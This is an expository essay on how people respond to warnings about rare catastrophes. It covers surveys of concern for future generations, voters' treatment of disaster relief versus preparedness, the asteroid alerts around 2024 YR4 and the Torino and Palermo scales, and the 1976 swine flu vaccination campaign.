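According to a principle often traced to the Great Law of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy, people should consider how each decision will affect the seventh generation to come. In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) examined how close ordinary Americans come to this principle. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,876 people and counted 25 years as a generation.

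In the first study, researchers asked participants how many future generations we should have in mind when we make collective decisions. On a separate questionnaire, about a fifth of participants agreed strongly that people living 1,000 years from now matter, and agreed no less strongly about people living up to a million years from now. This group named 19 generations on average, and everyone else named nine. When a second sample was asked how far ahead governments should look, the averages were 14 and eight.

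These averages are probably too high. The question began by telling participants that protecting the world for future generations is a universal value that most people share, which encourages generous answers. The standard deviations were also nearly twice the averages. Since nobody can name fewer than zero generations, a spread that wide means a few people named very large numbers and the typical answer was below the average.

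In another study, participants placed the present generation and each of the next 50 in the rings of a "moral circle", scored from 0 (no moral concern) to 3 (the most). Among those who didn't care equally about all generations, the average score first fell below 1 at the eighth generation, where it was 0.92. Law and colleagues see a match with the seventh-generation principle, but 0.92 is hardly different from 1, and the seventh generation stands out mainly because the researchers chose 1 as the cutoff. When people had only 100 points of concern to share between the present and the next 100 generations, they kept more than half for the present.

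The researchers then tested whether a short exercise from *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, could extend people's concern. Participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail where a child would soon walk, and decided whether to pick up the pieces. They then read that it makes no difference whether the child cuts herself next week or in a hundred years, and that present people have a duty to protect future ones. Finally, they spent two or three minutes writing about what they could do to help.

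People who did the exercise reported more concern for future generations than those who did not (d = 0.34), and placed more generations inside the circle. The researchers estimated that concern extended about 250 years without the exercise and 1,000 years with it. That difference seems much larger than a d of 0.34, probably because average concern declines slowly across later generations, so a small rise moves the point where it crosses a threshold much further into the future. Concern for the present generation rose too, which suggests that people don't have to care less about those alive today to care more about future generations.

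The comparison group did no exercise, while the other participants had just read an argument for one side and written an essay supporting it, so they could easily guess which answers the researchers hoped for. The researchers measured concern immediately afterwards and did not test whether it lasted, or whether it would hold when a choice required a sacrifice.

People may also think less of those who speak up for the distant future. Law and colleagues report that, in their earlier experiments, people judged someone who helped many people in the far future as less moral and less trustworthy than someone who helped fewer people sooner.

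### Votes for relief

Governments choose between present and future victims when they divide a budget. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines whether American voters reward the president's party for spending on natural disaster relief, preparedness, or both. It combines federal spending records and estimates of disaster damage with results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in over 3,000 counties. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants to families and local governments. Preparedness included flood-control works and planning for hurricanes and earthquakes.

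A simple comparison of counties would mislead, because a county that gets a lot of relief may differ from others in many ways. Healy and Malhotra therefore estimated an equation of this form:

vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share

The county effect removes whatever stays the same about a county, such as its position on the Gulf coast, and the year effect removes whatever affected the whole country in that election, such as a recession. The analysis then tests whether the president's party did better than expected in a county that had recently received more money than usual.

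Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person in a county gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, and on average each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Federal spending matched these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

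This spending was not assigned at random. Healy and Malhotra found that counties received about 1.8 per cent more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had previously given the president's party. Their equation controls for the previous vote, but it cannot fully account for a county that was already moving towards the party for other reasons.

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". But one of their results makes it doubtful that voters were choosing present victims over future ones. Relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals. Relief for a whole community, such as grants for clearing debris, won none, although its victims had already suffered. Almost all preparedness spending also goes to whole communities, and only 0.4 per cent of it went to individuals. Voters may therefore have been rewarding direct payments,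 and too few of these were for preparedness to test whether voters would reward those as well.

### How a dollar becomes fifteen

The widely repeated estimate that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage comes from the same paper. For this estimate, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county during one four-year election cycle with preparedness spending over the previous two cycles. They again used county and year effects, and also controlled for earlier damage and relief. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending went with a 0.105 per cent fall in damage.

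Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle in the last three cycles studied, so a fall of 0.105 per cent is worth $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1 per cent increase cost $6.7 million. Each extra dollar therefore saved $7.37 in a single cycle.

Flood defences keep working after that, but they wear out, and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent wear a year, or 17 and 26 per cent over four years. The benefits of all later cycles then add up to 7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1), or a little over $15.

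The figure is much less certain than its fame suggests. The estimate of 0.105 has a standard error of 0.042, so the data are compatible with a total saving of about $3 to $27 per dollar spent. The figure is also an average for past projects. Governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less. On the other hand, the calculation counts only property and crops, not lives. Even a saving of $3 per dollar would make preparedness a good investment.

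Healy and Malhotra could estimate what a dollar of prevention saves only because floods and storms happen often. In 95 per cent of their observations, the county had suffered at least one event that caused $50,000 or more of damage in the three years before an election. For an asteroid impact, or a pandemic worse than any on record, there is no series of damage figures from which to make such an estimate.

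### Why a sensible voter might distrust prevention

Even fully rational voters might discourage politicians from spending enough on prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which such voters know that politicians spend less on prevention than would be good for the voters, yet re-elect those politicians at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

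This is possible because voters know less than politicians do. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) models voters who cannot tell how likely a disaster was or whether a politician is corrupt. In the model, a corrupt politician will pay for prevention even where nobody needs it, because he can take a cut of the contract.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the suspicion arises. Suppose that one town in five needs a levee and that 30 per cent of mayors are corrupt. Honest mayors build a levee only where the town needs one, and corrupt mayors always build. Then 44 per cent of mayors build a levee (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44), and 68 per cent of those are corrupt (0.3 ÷ 0.44). A voter who sees a new levee, and knows nothing else, should raise her estimate of the chance that her mayor is corrupt from 30 to 68 per cent. An honest mayor who wants to keep the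 job then has a reason not to build even where the town needs a levee. Relief arouses less suspicion, because after a flood everybody can see that people need help.

If this is right, a warning can fail even when people care about future victims, because people cannot check whether the warning is true. The person who asks for money to prevent a catastrophe may also be the one who would spend it. But the model shows only that such behaviour could be rational, not that voters reason this way.

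Hartmann's experiment in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year, is some evidence that people and governments don't do less for future victims. He showed rural voters pairs of invented candidates for parliament and asked which they preferred. The candidates' preparedness and relief efforts varied at random, as did the results. This design, a conjoint experiment, lets researchers measure how much each feature adds to a candidate's appeal. Voters rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness efforts. But when they learned that the preparedness had worked, they valued it about as much as relief that had worked. Hartmann concludes that voters expect preparedness to fail more often. He found no sign that fear of corruption caused this pessimism.

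### What voters say they want

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about prevention instead of inferring their wishes from elections. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and disaster relief. Without further information, the median person put 48 per cent into preparedness, a far larger share than the federal government does.

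The researchers first had a randomly chosen third of the sample read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. These people put an average of $49.7 million into preparedness, compared with $44.4 million among people who had read nothing about costs. The information had about the same effect on Republicans and Democrats, but the increase was modest given the claim that preparation could have prevented over nine tenths of the damage.

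Cost had a similarly weak effect on support. Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage and varied its cost at random. Average support on a ten-point scale was 6.3 when the dam cost $14 million and 6.8 when it cost $2 million.

In this survey, neither people's own reports of being caught up in disasters nor official records of damage in their county predicted how they divided the money. Wiener's account, in which people neglect catastrophes partly because no experience calls them to mind, suggests that people who had lived through a disaster would put more into preparedness. People who thought extreme weather was likely to hit their county did not put more into it either. More patient people did, by about two percentage points. These are correlations, and a hurricane is much smaller than a global catastrophe, but they are a reason to doubt that raising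 people's estimate of a danger is enough to make them pay for protection.

Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed the public and state legislators for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022). The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. The researchers told people what their state spent on each and what past disasters had cost it, and on average people wanted about six times as much spending on both. Because this would leave the balance between the two budgets unchanged, it is better evidence that voters want more protection of every kind than that they want to move money from relief to prevention. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of the research by the 2035 Initiative, adds that information about past costs could win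 voters over without any forecast of future damage; no such information exists for a catastrophe that has not happened.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the idea that voters are short-sighted. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Support for prevention fell slightly when people had read the arguments for relief, but remained well above support for relief. Support was similar when the researchers repeated the main questions in 2023, after the Covid-19 pandemic had faded from the news. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical governors more for spending on prevention than on relief.

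Prevention was easier to support in this survey than it is in politics, because the researchers told respondents that it means spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which implies that it succeeds. Hartmann's voters also valued preparedness that worked, but they doubted that it would work, and the survey's wording left no way to measure that doubt.

However, Gilens and colleagues collected American ballot measures on disaster prevention and found that they were as likely to pass as other measures. People who vote on such a measure have at least heard of it, but few voters learn what a president spent on flood control. This could explain why voters favour prevention in surveys and ignore it in elections. Short, one of the researchers, advises officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain it, according to Georgia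 Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

A recent disaster can show people why they need protection from future ones. Experts had called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in early 2005, but large-scale action came only after Katrina. In 2006, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, after supporters cited Katrina in their ballot argument. Healy and Malhotra, who describe the case, think such effects fade. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairs to the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked somewhat different questions, which may account for part of the fall.

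Some governments do prepare without waiting for voters to ask. Bussell (2025), in *Shocks and Politics*, argues that this happens where the ruling elite has a motive to prepare and the state is able to. Voters can also learn to value preparation. Hartmann's participants judged six pairs of candidates in a row, and those who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed became more likely to reward it. People who live beside a river that floods every year might learn in the same way, but most voters would never see a programme against a once-in-a-century pandemic work.

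## How have astronomers warned of asteroid impacts?

Asteroid impacts have caused almost no recorded deaths, yet the United States and European countries pay for permanent searches for dangerous asteroids. Astronomers won that support over several decades, helped by a novel, a comet's collision with Jupiter and an asteroid's explosion over Russia.

### From Clarke's novel to a permanent search

Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973) opens with an asteroid that devastates northern Italy in 2077, after which governments set up a search called Project Spaceguard. In 1992 a NASA working group proposed a real search, named it the Spaceguard Survey and credited Clarke with the name. The novel's influence beyond the name is harder to establish. The group existed because Congress had asked NASA in 1990 to study how to find more asteroids, and by then scientists had evidence that an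 impact had wiped out the dinosaurs.

The group wanted a network of six new telescopes, which would find over 90 per cent of the threatening asteroids wider than a kilometre within 25 years, but nobody built it. In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark scars, some as wide as Earth. That same week a committee of the House of Representatives voted for NASA to catalogue comets and asteroids over a kilometre wide within ten years, and in 1998 NASA adopted a similar goal. The timing is good evidence that the comet influenced the vote. The comet harmed nobody, but it gave people a recent example of an impact, and Wiener thinks rare catastrophes lack such examples.

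In February 2013 a rock about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of about half a megaton of TNT. The explosion damaged over 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people, according to Borzych (2025) in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*. Later that year the United Nations endorsed two new bodies. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) shares observations and issues warnings, and space agencies would use the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group to plan a mission to deflect an asteroid.

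A UN working group had drafted both proposals before the Chelyabinsk explosion, and delegates were already meeting in Vienna to discuss them when it happened. At most, the explosion made the decision easier. NASA's budget for finding asteroids was also growing before the explosion, from about $4 million in 2009 to $20 million in 2012. It doubled to $40 million by 2014, partly because NASA was also looking for an asteroid that a spacecraft could capture.

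### The Torino scale

As searches improved, astronomers found more asteroids that they could not immediately rule out as threats. They debated whether to keep such cases secret, and a working group of the International Astronomical Union firmly chose openness, according to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*. In 1999 the union adopted the Torino scale, which the planetary scientist Richard Binzel had designed, to explain these cases to the public. The scale is named after Turin (Torino), where the astronomers met.

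The scale has two inputs, the probability of a collision and the energy that the collision would release. Energy depends heavily on size. An asteroid twice as wide has eight times the mass, so at the same speed it hits with eight times the energy. Each combination of the two inputs gets a whole number from 0 to 10, which NASA currently explains roughly as follows:

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
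| 0 | White | The chance of a collision is effectively zero, or the object is too small to matter |
| 1 | Green | A routine discovery that gives the public no cause for attention |
| 2 | Yellow | A fairly close pass, with a collision very unlikely |
| 3 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction |
| 4 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision that could devastate a region |
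| 5–7 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of regional (5) or global (6 and 7) catastrophe |
| 8–10 | Red | A certain collision, with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) effects |

The scale's wording used to be more alarming. It originally described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern", and now describes them as "meriting attention by astronomers". Binzel told MIT News that critics thought the old scale was scaring people, the opposite of its purpose. The new wording also emphasises that further observations will probably bring the level down to 0. The calculations stayed the same. Binzel did not cite any test of how readers reacted to the two versions.

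The astronomers announced the change in April 2005, a few months after an asteroid now called Apophis had reached level 4. In December 2004 Apophis, over 300 metres wide, appeared to have an almost 3 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2029. The alert didn't cause the rewording, because Binzel and his colleagues had already published the new text in autumn 2004. The alert lasted only a few days. Astronomers found Apophis in images taken three months before its discovery (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*), and the longer record ruled out the 2029 impact. Much of the public never heard about the alert because it happened over Christmas.

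### The 2024 YR4 alert

On 27 December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered a small asteroid that had passed Earth two days before. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4. NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and an Italian service called NEODyS independently calculate the chance of impacts. All three soon found a chance of about 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000, that the asteroid would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Within days it was at level 1 on the Torino scale, which asteroids reach two or three times a year.

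Radar measures an asteroid's distance very precisely, but only while the asteroid is close. Borzych reports that the Goldstone radar in California could have observed 2024 YR4 until about 29 December, but its operators did not know that the object mattered. The more powerful radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico could have followed the asteroid for longer, but the telescope collapsed in 2020. Lance Benner, a NASA radar specialist, thinks Arecibo would probably have removed the asteroid from the risk list early on. Without radar data, the public watched the odds of an impact change for almost two months.

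On 21 January the three centres' estimates ranged from about 0.5 to 0.99 per cent. According to Farnocchia's *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, the centres compared their methods that week. They accepted small differences but agreed that they should all cross 1 per cent at the same time. As a result, the public did not see ESA put the asteroid at level 3 while NASA put it at level 1. All three centres passed 1 per cent on 27 January, and because the asteroid was probably more than 50 metres wide, it went to level 3.

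IAWN has to issue a warning when an object over 10 metres wide has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth. On 28 January NASA alerted other American agencies in an email that included the sentence "This is not an exercise." The next day IAWN notified the UN for the first time in its history, and the UN then informed its member states. Astronomers had to explain a chance of about 1 in 77 that the asteroid would hit nearly eight years later, unlike those in the film *Don't Look Up* (2021), who warn of a comet that is almost certain to hit within months.

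At a meeting in Vienna on 4 February, IAWN (2025) agreed to issue another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10 per cent, fell below 1 per cent, or was still above 1 per cent when the asteroid faded from view around April. In that last case, astronomers would have had to wait until 2028 to observe it again. The space agencies in the advisory group decided it was too early to plan a mission.

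The full Moon prevented observations for about a week in mid-February. On 18 February the estimated chance of impact peaked, at 3.1 per cent for NASA, 2.8 per cent for ESA and 2.3 per cent for NEODyS. The next day, observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved ESA's figure, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). NASA's estimate fell to 1.5 per cent that day and then to 0.28 per cent, NBC New York reported. IAWN sent its all-clear on 24 February, by which time NASA put the chance at 0.004 per cent. On 8 March the analysts formally excluded an impact in 2032, according to *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025).

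The Moon was still at risk. In June 2025 NASA put the chance of a lunar impact at 4.3 per cent, and the asteroid was by then too faint for any telescope except the James Webb Space Telescope. Webb observed it again on 18 and 26 February 2026, and on 5 March NASA and ESA announced that it would miss the Moon too. NASA expects it to pass about 21,200 km above the lunar surface. The prediction changed because astronomers had learned more precisely where the asteroid would be, and NASA stressed that its path had not changed.

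### Why the odds rose before they vanished

A few weeks of observations cannot determine exactly where an asteroid will be eight years later. They leave a long, thin strip of possible positions, which may include Earth's. Suppose Earth is on the strip, the strip is 100 Earth-widths long, and every position on it is equally likely. Earth then covers one hundredth of the strip, so the chance of a collision is 1 per cent.

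New observations shorten the strip of positions the asteroid could pass through. If the strip shrinks to 32 Earth-widths and still includes Earth, the chance of impact is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. If it shrinks and no longer includes Earth, the chance is zero. The odds change only because astronomers have ruled out some of the possible positions, while the asteroid stays on the same path.

Of 100 asteroids that each have a 1 per cent chance of hitting, about 32 will still have Earth on the strip when it has shrunk to 32 Earth widths, and their odds will have tripled to about 3.1 per cent. The odds for the other 68 will have dropped to zero, so the average is still about 1 per cent (0.32 × 3.1 per cent). If astronomers keep measuring, the odds for about 99 of the 100 will eventually drop to zero, and about one will hit.

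ESA called the rise and fall of 2024 YR4's impact odds a well-understood pattern, which is true and probably reassured people. But the odds for an asteroid that was going to hit would rise the same way at first. When the odds reached 3.1 per cent, the public could reasonably expect them to fall to zero, though about one asteroid in 32 with those odds would hit.

De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give the asteroid's possible positions as distances along a line through the region where it will pass. Before the new Webb observations, the best estimate of its position was −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if it passed between −260,500 and −257,870 km, a stretch 2,630 km long.

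Positions near the best estimate are more likely than distant ones, so the equal-chances rule needs a correction. The middle of the Moon's stretch is about 0.43 standard deviations from the best estimate, where the standard bell curve has a height of 0.364. The chance is about 0.364 × 2,630 ÷ 23,000, or 4.2 per cent, close to NASA's 4.3. After the observations, the best estimate was −280,610 km and the standard deviation was 720 km. The Moon's stretch was then about 28 standard deviations away, so the chance was practically zero.

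### What a single number leaves out

One complaint about the Torino scale is that it ignores how soon an impact might happen. In *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) pointed out that an asteroid gets the same level whether the possible impact is 90 days or 90 years away. Binzel had already recommended in *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000) that astronomers always report the level together with the date of the encounter. NASA's descriptions of levels 3 and 4 also call for public attention if the encounter is less than a decade away, as it was for 2024 YR4.

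The scale also leaves out the background risk, which is the chance that some other object of at least the same energy will hit Earth first. Chesley and colleagues proposed a second measure for specialists, now called the Palermo scale:

R = P ÷ (f × T)

P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and f is the yearly frequency of impacts with at least as much energy. The estimate for f is 0.03 × E^(−0.8), where E is the energy in megatons. The score is the base-10 logarithm of R, which is P / (f × T). A score of 0 means the impact is as likely as the background risk, and −1 means it is a tenth as likely.

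A stony asteroid 60 metres wide, arriving at 17 km a second, would release about 10 megatons, some 20 times the energy released at Chelyabinsk. This makes f about 0.0048 a year, and f × T about 0.038 for the 7.9 years that remained at the end of January 2025. The chance of impact was then about 1.5 per cent, so R was about 0.4 and the score about −0.4. ESA's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025) gives −0.43. The asteroid 2002 NT7 scored higher on the Palermo scale in 2002 (+0.18), but never rose above level 1 on the Torino scale.

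On this measure, the asteroid that made headlines around the world was less of a threat than the background. But the conclusion depends on f, which implies an impact of 10 megatons or more about every 210 years. Farnocchia estimates that impacts of this size happen about every 5,000 years on average, which would make the same 1.5 per cent chance over nine times the background. The two estimates may define the size class slightly differently, but that can hardly explain most of the gap. Anyone adding the background risk to public warnings would therefore have had to choose between two very different messages. Chesley and colleagues themselves thought that the Torino scale's omissions made it more suitable for the public.

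A different objection fits 2024 YR4 better. Britt (2005), in *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, quotes the researcher Benny Peiser, who argued that the central issue is the reliability of the data, which neither scale shows. A 1 per cent chance of impact calculated after five weeks of observations is likely to change soon, unlike one calculated after five years. Borzych found that journalists commonly asked why the probability kept changing. Astronomers could have answered this in advance by saying how much the estimate was likely to change, and when.

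### What NASA and ESA learned about public messages

Todd Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a placement at NASA's planetary defence office, interviewed 36 experts and reviewed some 900 emails for his account of the alert. He judges the public messages successful overall because the information was open, accurate and consistent between agencies, and most coverage was not sensational. ESA advised its partners to state the known facts, avoid speculation and point out that a 1 per cent chance of impact is also a 99 per cent chance of a miss. NASA said little at first, to avoid dramatising a risk that would probably disappear. ESA published more information sooner, and a few news outlets took NASA's restraint for a lack of interest. Staff at NASA's asteroid centre have since suggested a web page of basic facts that managers would approve in advance.

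The Torino scale seems to have played little part in the headlines. Borzych lists dozens of news headlines and links, and none of them mentions the scale. Many give the odds, and about ten call the asteroid a "city-killer" or something similar. Journalists had found their own vivid description, and rewording the scale could not have prevented that.

The agencies also had to decide whether to show who might be harmed. They could have published a map of the risk corridor, the band of places where the asteroid might land. NASA held back because its staff thought the map would leave out the much larger region of space in which the asteroid would miss Earth. An amateur scientist posted a fairly accurate corridor anyway. A newspaper then redrew it so that it crossed several more countries, and some smaller papers copied the mistake.

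Borzych's review has limits as evidence. He worked for the office whose performance he was assessing, and he judged the messages mainly by what journalists published, which doesn't show how frightened people were or how likely they thought the impact was. The hundreds of thousands of views that NASA's social media posts received measure only attention.

The effect on astronomers is easier to document. Level 3 brought extra observing time on some of the world's most powerful telescopes, according to Live Science's *'Potentially hazardous' asteroid 2024 YR4 was Earth's first real-life planetary defense test*, and those observations ruled out the threat. The warning led to action, though by specialists who already had the means to act. At level 1, however, radar operators and others who could have helped had not heard about the asteroid. When another asteroid briefly reached level 1 in April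 2025, IAWN tried out automatic alerts and a shared chat channel.

Asteroid alerts may soon become more common. Two new observatories, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's NEO Surveyor space telescope, should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers find now, though better tracking may also quickly rule out an impact for many of them. The experiments on rare risks suggest that warnings work less well on people who have already come through a risk safely. If so, repeated alerts with no impact could make the public less likely to heed a warning when an asteroid is really on its way.

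### Invented asteroids

Scientists and officials also practise with invented asteroids. For the Planetary Defense Conference in May 2025, NASA scientists prepared a scenario in which astronomers had just discovered a threatening asteroid. Wheeler, Dotson and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Risk Assessment*, calculated that if this asteroid hit, it would have about a 51 per cent chance of damaging populated areas, most likely within 40 to 110 km of the explosion. They labelled their slides, which anyone could find online, as a hypothetical exercise.

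The space agencies' advisory group was in the middle of an exercise when a real asteroid, 2024 YR4, crossed the threshold. The group decided it was too early to plan a real mission and returned to the exercise. Comparing the two cases, Borzych concludes that participants in exercises had traditionally begun planning how to deflect an asteroid too early, at level 1. About 60 asteroids had reached level 1 since 1999 without going any higher, and all of them had dropped to 0. Exercises may give officials a false idea of how most alerts end, because an invented asteroid has to remain dangerous for planners to have anything to practise.

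Asteroid warnings can show whether a response is possible. After the alert about 2024 YR4, NASA engineers worked out what they could have done if the odds of impact had kept rising. In theory, a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could have reached the asteroid in February 2027, almost two years before its next close pass. Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said nobody could currently prepare such a mission that quickly.

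The asteroid Apophis will pass Earth safely on 13 April 2029, giving the agencies a real event to use in communicating asteroid risk. The UN has made 2029 the International Year of Asteroid Awareness and Planetary Defence. In February 2026 ESA awarded contracts for Ramses, its mission to Apophis.

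## How have health officials warned of pandemics before they start?

Astronomers tracking the asteroid 2024 YR4 could give the public an object, a date and a chance of impact. Nobody can do that for the next pandemic, because the virus that will cause it may be circulating unnoticed in animals or may not exist yet. Health officials have often pointed to the deaths in earlier pandemics instead. A novelist once caught a president's attention with a fictional epidemic, and governments and research centres run exercises in which officials manage a simulated pandemic. COVID-19 has since killed millions of people, so we can also see how governments act when a pandemic has real victims.

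### The dead of 1918

In early 1976 flu broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Most had that winter's ordinary strain, but a few samples contained swine flu, a virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests showed the virus had passed from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insiders' account of what followed. David Sencer was then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that proposed the response.

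The CDC had to decide quickly because manufacturers, who grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the year's order and usually slaughtered their roosters afterwards. Once they did, they couldn't start again for months. On 13 March the agency recommended that the federal government buy enough vaccine for the whole population. In its memo, it argued that the administration could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

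According to Sencer and Millar, the CDC deliberately played down 1918 and compared the threat with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Other officials talked about 1918 a great deal, and an aide to the health secretary raised it in a memo to the White House. In *Cooper Endorses*, a chapter of their study of the affair, Neustadt and Fineberg describe a health department staff meeting that turned to stories of 1918 as soon as someone explained the problem. One participant told them that everyone understood the pandemic might not happen, "but lots of us had tales to tell".

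On 24 March 1976, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone against swine flu. In his speech, *Remarks Announcing the National Swine Flu Immunization Program* (1976), he reminded the country that 548,000 Americans had died in the 1918 pandemic, and admitted that nobody knew how serious the new threat was. A White House fact sheet in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library gives the death toll of the 1968 pandemic as just over 33,000 Americans, about a sixteenth of the 1918 figure. It also states that the president wanted to avoid an outbreak like that of 1918, and that there was no evidence of spread beyond the army base.

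People knew from 1918 how bad a pandemic could be, but not how likely one was. Sencer's paper called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and put no number on it. The memory of 1918 probably made the proposal to vaccinate everyone easier to approve, but it can't fully explain the campaign, because the CDC played down the comparison while recommending it.

### What the false alarm cost

The pandemic never came, and the vaccination campaign went badly from the start. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover them against injury claims, which made people suspect that something was wrong with it. Newspapers reported that the campaign cost $1.9 billion, but its share of a larger spending bill was $137 million. Three elderly people died after being vaccinated at the same clinic. Investigators found no evidence linking the deaths to the vaccine, but the press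 coverage was so intense that the news anchor Walter Cronkite criticized it on television.

Doctors then began to find cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* puts the early estimate at about seven times the normal rate. Because the disorder is rare, that meant only about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, or roughly 450 among the 45 million people vaccinated. Officials would have accepted that risk during a deadly pandemic, but nobody could find the virus outside Fort Dix. On 16 December, after ten weeks, officials suspended the campaign, and it never resumed on a large scale. In February 1977 a new health secretary dismissed Sencer.

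Sencer and Millar put the financial loss at under $500 million in 2006 prices, far less than a pandemic would cost. The damage to trust is harder to measure, but *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* links the episode to a loss of public confidence in decision-making and to lasting effects on people's willingness to be vaccinated.

Those responsible mostly stood by the decision. HuffPost reports that Ford later said "you ought to gamble on the side of caution". The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who had warned of a pandemic in the *New York Times* before he knew about Fort Dix, also defends the decision in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, arguing that he based his advice on the science available in an unprecedented situation. Sencer and Millar think it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

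All of them had recommended or ordered the campaign, so their verdict isn't independent. It is also unfair to judge them only by what happened, but they could have acted on an objection raised at the time by one member of the CDC's advisory committee, who wanted the government to buy the vaccine and store it. Only the eggs were urgent, so officials could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided in the autumn whether to use it. They replied that once the flu reappeared, it might spread faster than any vaccination campaign. That fear was reasonable, but by the autumn they had months of evidence that the virus was not spreading. Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, and that making the campaign a presidential initiative made it harder to stop.

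### A president reads a thriller

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a deranged scientist who releases an engineered virus in New York. Preston had already written *The Hot Zone*, a nonfiction bestseller about Ebola. President Bill Clinton read the novel and discussed it with two reporters in January 1999. In *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad*, he says that he often read futuristic novels for thrills, but that "sometimes people with an imagination are not wrong". He found this one interesting, especially because Preston's sources seemed credible.

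In April 1998 Clinton held a meeting on bioterrorism with scientists and members of his cabinet. The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in TIME, wrote that he called it because he had read Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*. The scientists impressed him so much that he asked them to brief senior defence and health officials. That October he signed a budget of about $51 million for a civilian stockpile of drugs and vaccines, which became the Strategic National Stockpile. In early 1999 the health secretary, Donna Shalala, opened an article about the government's plans with the novel's story.

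Clinton told the reporters that he had been asking his staff for years to think about the threat. He cited the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the attack on the Tokyo subway, the Soviet weapons programmes and the advice of scientists working on the human genome. This is consistent with Crenshaw's account if he was already worried and the novel prompted him to call the meeting. On either account, the experts did much of the persuading. The novel gave them the chance to make their case to the president, which matters a good deal, but his reaction is not evidence of how ordinary readers respond.

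Critics thought this was a poor way to make policy. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) quotes C. J. Peters, a leading CDC virus expert, as saying there was "no way in hell" Preston's virus would work. The biologist Norton Zinder complained of a "threat industry" that made a living from scaring people. The administration had requested $300 million to prepare for chemical and biological attacks. In 1997, tuberculosis killed 3 million people and malaria perhaps 2.7 million, while Ebola killed about 25 people a year. The magazine wanted the money spent on vaccines for common diseases instead.

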